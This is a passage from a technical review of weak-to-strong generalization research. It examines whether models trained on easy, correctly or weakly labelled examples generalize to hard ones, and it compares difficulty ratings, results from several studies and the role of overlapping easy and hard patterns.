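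## Third explanation: lessons from easy examples reach only so far

Difficulty itself can make a supervisor's errors systematic. Burns and colleagues noted in 2023 that a weak supervisor will do well on easy items and badly on hard ones. To beat its supervisor, the student then has to apply what it learned from reliable labels on easy items to the hard ones. A harder task gives the student fewer reliable labels to learn from and requires it to generalise further from them, so recovery should be lower.

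Having more hard items does not lower PGR by itself, though. Suppose that on a two-way task all three models get the easy items right. On the hard items the supervisor guesses, the student has accuracy *t* and the ceiling model has accuracy *h*. If a share *e* of the items is easy, then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{(1-e)(t-0.5)}{(1-e)(h-0.5)} = \frac{t-0.5}{h-0.5}.$$

When *t* is 70% and *h* is 90%, PGR is 0.5 whether 10% or 90% of the items are hard. Adding hard items affects PGR only if it leaves the student worse at hard items than training on correct labels would have.

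Researchers can study this separately from the effect of wrong labels by training a model on easy examples with correct labels and testing it on hard ones. This experiment is known as easy-to-hard generalization, and it requires a difficulty rating for each example.

### Four ways to rate an example

Chess puzzles come with Elo ratings, which reflect how well people of known strength solve them. Most language datasets have no similar ratings, so Burns and colleagues made their own in two ways.

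One measure of an item's difficulty is the size of the smallest model that reliably gets it right after training on correct labels for other items. Suppose four models are ordered from smallest to largest, and all but the second get an item right. The item's difficulty is then the size of the third model, because the smallest model's success was probably luck.

For the other rating, they repeatedly asked GPT-4 which of two questions was easier and turned its answers into Elo scores. These scores agreed fairly well with human difficulty levels on MATH, but the different ratings agreed much less on some language tasks. GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as hard, although the extra context can make them easier for small models.

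*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* used item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest version, a model of ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *β* correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}.$$

This is the same S-shaped curve as in reward modelling, applied to the difference between ability and difficulty. Fitting the formula to many models' answers estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. If every model has answered every question, ranking the questions by estimated difficulty gives the same order as ranking them by how many models got each one wrong.

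The paper rated question difficulty using answers from more than 4,000 models for each of six datasets. These ratings often didn't match human measures of difficulty. Their correlation with the number of solution steps was 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH. Answer length correlated positively with rated difficulty on MATH (0.56) but negatively on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge (−0.28).

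Some of this disagreement may come from wrong labels, which make a question look hard for models, as with the ImageNet pictures that every classifier missed.

### The 2023 tests with correct labels

On chess, Burns and colleagues trained models only on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300. Each training set had 50,000 puzzles, except the one with the lowest cutoff, for which the dataset had only enough for 25,000. Even the models trained on the easiest puzzles did well on the full test set and beat the same models without finetuning. But on puzzles rated 2000 and above, they were only as accurate as the models without finetuning, or slightly less accurate.

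Training on easy puzzles often improved models' performance on puzzles rated 1500 or higher, well outside the range they had trained on. A player who solves half of the puzzles rated 1200 should solve only about 15% of those rated 1500. On the hardest puzzles, though, training may have encouraged models to play the kind of move that solves easy ones, such as an obvious capture or check.

This limit does not explain the low recovery on chess very well. Training on easy puzzles with correct answers improved overall accuracy, but training on a much weaker supervisor's moves left some students below their zero-shot accuracy. Wrong labels on hard puzzles therefore seem to have hurt accuracy more than leaving those puzzles out would have.

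If so, removing unreliable labels should help. On both chess and language tasks, keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped only when the labels were very bad. Uzunoğlu and colleagues had more success in 2026 with their trust network, which evaluates each label using the weak supervisor's internal activations. Filtering improved the largest Qwen3 student's accuracy by six points. Its very weak supervisor got few puzzles right, and those were presumably easy for a model, so what the student learned from them must have carried over to many other puzzles.

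On language tasks, Burns and colleagues used the smallest-model rating of difficulty and kept the number of training items the same at every cutoff. Accuracy on the full test set generally rose as they allowed harder items into training, so training only on easy items tends to lower accuracy even when every label is correct. Large models still often did well after training on easy items. Small models improved as the cutoff rose, then got worse once the training set included items too hard for them to learn.

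Easy training items worked better when Burns and colleagues chose them by GPT-4's ratings. They warned that this could be because noise in the ratings put some hard items in the easy group, so the model trained on those too.

### Two studies that disagree

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that easy questions were nearly as good for training as hard ones. They mainly used Llama 2 70B, a base model, on ARC, GSM8K, StrategyQA (yes-or-no trivia that requires combining facts), and science and maths questions from MMLU. They rated the difficulty of questions by six human measures, including school grade, expert judgement and number of reasoning steps, and one model-based measure. The model learned from eight or ten examples in its prompt, or from 160 training items.

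They measured success on hard test questions as

$$\frac{\text{accuracy after easy training} - \text{accuracy without training}}{\text{accuracy after hard training} - \text{accuracy without training}}.$$

Unlike PGR, this measure uses the strong model's own untrained accuracy as its baseline. It was usually between 70% and 100%. In one experiment, Mixtral, another open model, answered college science and maths questions after seeing ten examples from third grade, eighth grade, high school or college. Its accuracy was between 52.8% and 55.3% whichever level the examples came from.

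Easy questions can even work better than hard ones if the hard ones are difficult to label. When Hase and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10% of the high-school questions and 20% of the college questions, training on the high-school questions gave better results on college questions. But easy examples helped less as the gap in difficulty grew. When Llama 2 answered college questions, switching its prompt examples from eighth grade to third grade lowered the share recovered from 74% to 57%.

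In 2025, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* found much weaker transfer. The experimenters sorted each dataset by difficulty into ten equal groups, finetuned models on one group and tested them on the other nine. They used seven instruction-tuned models of 1 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Gains shrank as the difficulty gap between the training and test groups grew, and accuracy sometimes fell below the zero-shot level. On MMLU-Pro, a model trained on the easiest group did well on nearby groups but poorly on the harder half. Training on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones either.

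The paper suggests that human ratings of difficulty made earlier results look too good. If different questions are hard for people and for models, a set of questions that people find easy will include many that are hard for models.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose both ratings follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3. The easiest and hardest 30% of questions by human rating then differ on average by about 2.3 standard deviations on the human scale, but by only 0.7 on the model scale. The easiest and hardest 10% by model rating differ by 3.5 standard deviations on the model scale, about five times the 0.7 difference.

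The use of human ratings cannot fully explain the strong transfer, however, because Hase and colleagues also found it with a model-based measure, which rates a question by how well smaller models predict its answer after training on different amounts of data. Accuracy also fell as questions got harder by every measure they used, so the human ratings did capture some of what makes questions hard for models.

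The two studies also started from different models. Hase and colleagues mostly trained a base model, which had a lot to gain from learning how to answer, while the 2025 study trained models that already followed instructions. In the 2025 study, training on any group of ARC questions barely changed accuracy on the others. The paper counts this as a lack of transfer, but it also means that easy questions were about as useful as hard ones, which is what Hase and colleagues found on ARC.

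Some of the 2025 results are also noisy. An ARC group has only 117 questions, so an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 4 points. The MMLU-Pro groups have about 1,200 questions each, which makes the decline there more convincing. To find out how much the rating matters, researchers could split the same questions by both kinds of rating and train the same base model on each split.

Which difficulty rating matters for weak-to-strong training depends on the supervisor. People give reliable labels on questions they find easy, so the results with human ratings are encouraging for human supervision. In experiments where small models are the supervisors, model-based ratings are more relevant, and the 2025 study gives more reason to expect limited transfer.

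The training method also matters. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), models trained on short procedures, such as three-step plans, generally improved on longer ones, except when they were trained with plain supervised finetuning. Naive weak-to-strong training uses this kind of finetuning, as did the 2025 study. Models trained with a reinforcement-learning method generalized best.

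Training on a mixture of difficulties may work better still. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) trained students on a teacher's assessments of the students' answers to maths problems. Students trained on only very easy or only very hard problems generally did worse than those trained on a varied set.

In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues tried to make labels on easy examples more useful for hard ones by combining several predictors and adding unlabelled hard examples. They report that this sometimes helped, but that no technique worked reliably on all three challenges they designed.

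### Random and easy-to-hard splits with weak labels

*EnsemW2S* compared the usual random split of weak-to-strong training data with an easy-to-hard split. In the easy-to-hard split, the supervisor learns from easy questions and labels hard ones, and all models are tested on hard questions. The table shows the results for a single Qwen2.5 3B supervisor and a Qwen2.5 7B student. QuaRTz contains questions about how one quantity affects another, and math-mc contains multiple-choice maths problems.

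| Dataset | Split | Supervisor accuracy | Strong model trained only on the supervisor's data | Student accuracy | Ceiling accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Random | 54.0% | 56.0% | 56.7% | 59.4% | 0.51 |
| ARC | Easy-to-hard | 43.0% | 45.4% | 45.4% | 51.2% | 0.29 |
| QuaRTz | Random | 81.3% | 83.5% | 85.0% | 88.8% | 0.49 |
| QuaRTz | Easy-to-hard | 81.0% | 82.5% | 83.3% | 87.5% | 0.35 |
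| math-mc | Random | 61.7% | 62.9% | 62.9% | 65.9% | 0.28 |
| math-mc | Easy-to-hard | 50.2% | 49.0% | 55.9% | 60.9% | 0.53 |

PGR was lower with the easy-to-hard split on ARC and QuaRTz but higher on math-mc. For the math-mc supervisor on hard questions, the paper gives both 50.2% and 33.0%. Using 33.0% would raise PGR to 0.82, but that figure may be a copying error, since it also appears for a different test.

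Unlike the 2023 students, these students also trained on the supervisor's own data with correct labels. Compared with training the strong model on that data alone, adding the weak labels gave no improvement on hard ARC questions and a gain of about seven points on hard math-mc questions.

Before training, the strong model scored 34.0%, 56.1% and 26.7% on the three hard tests. By the measure Hase and colleagues used, training on easy questions alone recovered 66%, 84% and 65% of the improvement from training on hard questions. These results are close to the range they reported, even though small models had supplied the difficulty ratings for ARC and QuaRTz. The untrained scores were low, as in their study, so learning how to answer probably accounts for part of the gain.

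We can learn little about difficulty from the QuaRTz result, because the hard questions were barely harder for these models. The supervisor's accuracy was only 0.3 points lower on them. The difficulty ratings were based on the errors of Pythia 160M, a much smaller model that did little better than guessing on QuaRTz.

*EnsemW2S* also trained Pythia students on QuaRTz using only weak labels, as in the 2023 setup. For the six pairs whose supervisor had at least 410 million parameters, naive PGR ranged from −0.75 to −0.05 with the random split. With the easy-to-hard split, it was positive, at about 0.2, for five of the six pairs.

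This reversal mostly reflects differences in label accuracy. With the random split, the supervisors did 2 to 4 points better on the test than on the questions they labelled, while with the easy-to-hard split they usually did worse on the test. Students exceeded the accuracy of their training labels by about one point on average with either split, so hard questions did not reduce their gain.

### Examples that are both easy and hard

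Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, propose how lessons could pass from easy items to hard ones. Each item contains an easy pattern, a hard pattern or both. The weak supervisor can use only the easy pattern, while the strong student can use either. The overlap density is the share of items that contain both patterns.

Oh and colleagues give the example of recognising dogs in pictures, where a face is easy to learn and a tail is harder. A supervisor that knows only faces still correctly labels pictures that show both a face and a tail. The student can learn from those pictures what a tail looks like, and then recognise a dog when only its tail is visible.

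The table shows this calculation for three made-up tasks with 1,000 training items each. The supervisor is always right when the easy pattern is present and guesses between two answers when it is not.

| | Many overlaps | Few overlaps | No overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pattern only | 400 | 400 | 700 |
| Both patterns | 300 | 50 | 0 |
| Hard pattern only | 300 | 550 | 300 |
| Supervisor accuracy | 85% | 72.5% | 85% |
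| Correct labels among items with the hard pattern | 450 of 600 (75%) | 325 of 600 (54%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
| Ceiling accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With many overlaps, three quarters of the labels on items with the hard pattern are right, so a student can learn the pattern and reach 100% accuracy and a PGR of 1. With no overlaps, the labels contain no information about the hard pattern, so the student stays at 85% and PGR is 0. With few overlaps, the student can still learn the pattern, but correct labels outnumber wrong ones by only 50 instead of 300, so it needs about 36 times as many items to detect the majority.

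All three tasks have the same ceiling, so ceiling accuracy could not predict these differences in recovery. Supervisor accuracy could not predict them either, because it is 85% whether there are many overlaps or none.

The example assumes that the supervisor guesses at random. Suppose instead that it labels every item with only the hard pattern "no", and that half of the correct answers in each group are "yes". With many overlaps, 150 of the 300 "yes" items with the hard pattern would have wrong labels, so the student would have no majority of correct labels to learn from. Overlap therefore helps less if the supervisor's errors on hard items are systematic.

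In a simulation by Oh and colleagues with the same proportions as the first column, the supervisor reached 85.1%. A student trained on 75 items memorised the labels and did about as well as the supervisor on new items. A student trained on 2,000 items did better than the supervisor, and one trained on 20,000 became almost perfect before further training made it worse.

They also tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits, some dimmed to 2% of normal brightness to make them hard. Students with 500 training items did worse than their supervisors. Students with 1,000 or 1,500 items beat their supervisors by about two points, but the gain was under one point with 2,000 or 2,500. Accuracy varied by up to four points between runs, so these results support the idea only weakly.

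Shin and colleagues tested overlap on 19 of the language datasets from EleutherAI's replication, using linear probes on Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B. Nobody had marked which items contained both patterns, so they estimated which ones did. They treated items on which the supervisor had low confidence as having only the hard pattern. Among the rest, they counted an item as an overlap if the model's internal representation of it resembled that of a hard item. They then trained students on sets with different proportions of overlap.

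Student accuracy generally rose with the proportion of overlap. With too little overlap, students could do worse than their supervisors, while in the best cases they came close to their ceilings. However, varying the overlap probably also changes how many labels are wrong. Sets with more overlap contain fewer items on which the supervisor had low confidence, so more accurate labels could explain part of the improvement.

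A better test would vary the overlap while keeping label accuracy fixed. Overlap can explain why recovery differs between tasks only if it is rarer on tasks with low recovery. This experiment varied overlap within each dataset, so it didn't test that. In reward modelling, an overlap would be a pair of replies in which the better one has both an obvious and a subtle advantage. If subtle advantages mostly occur without obvious ones, the student would learn little about them from a weak supervisor's labels.
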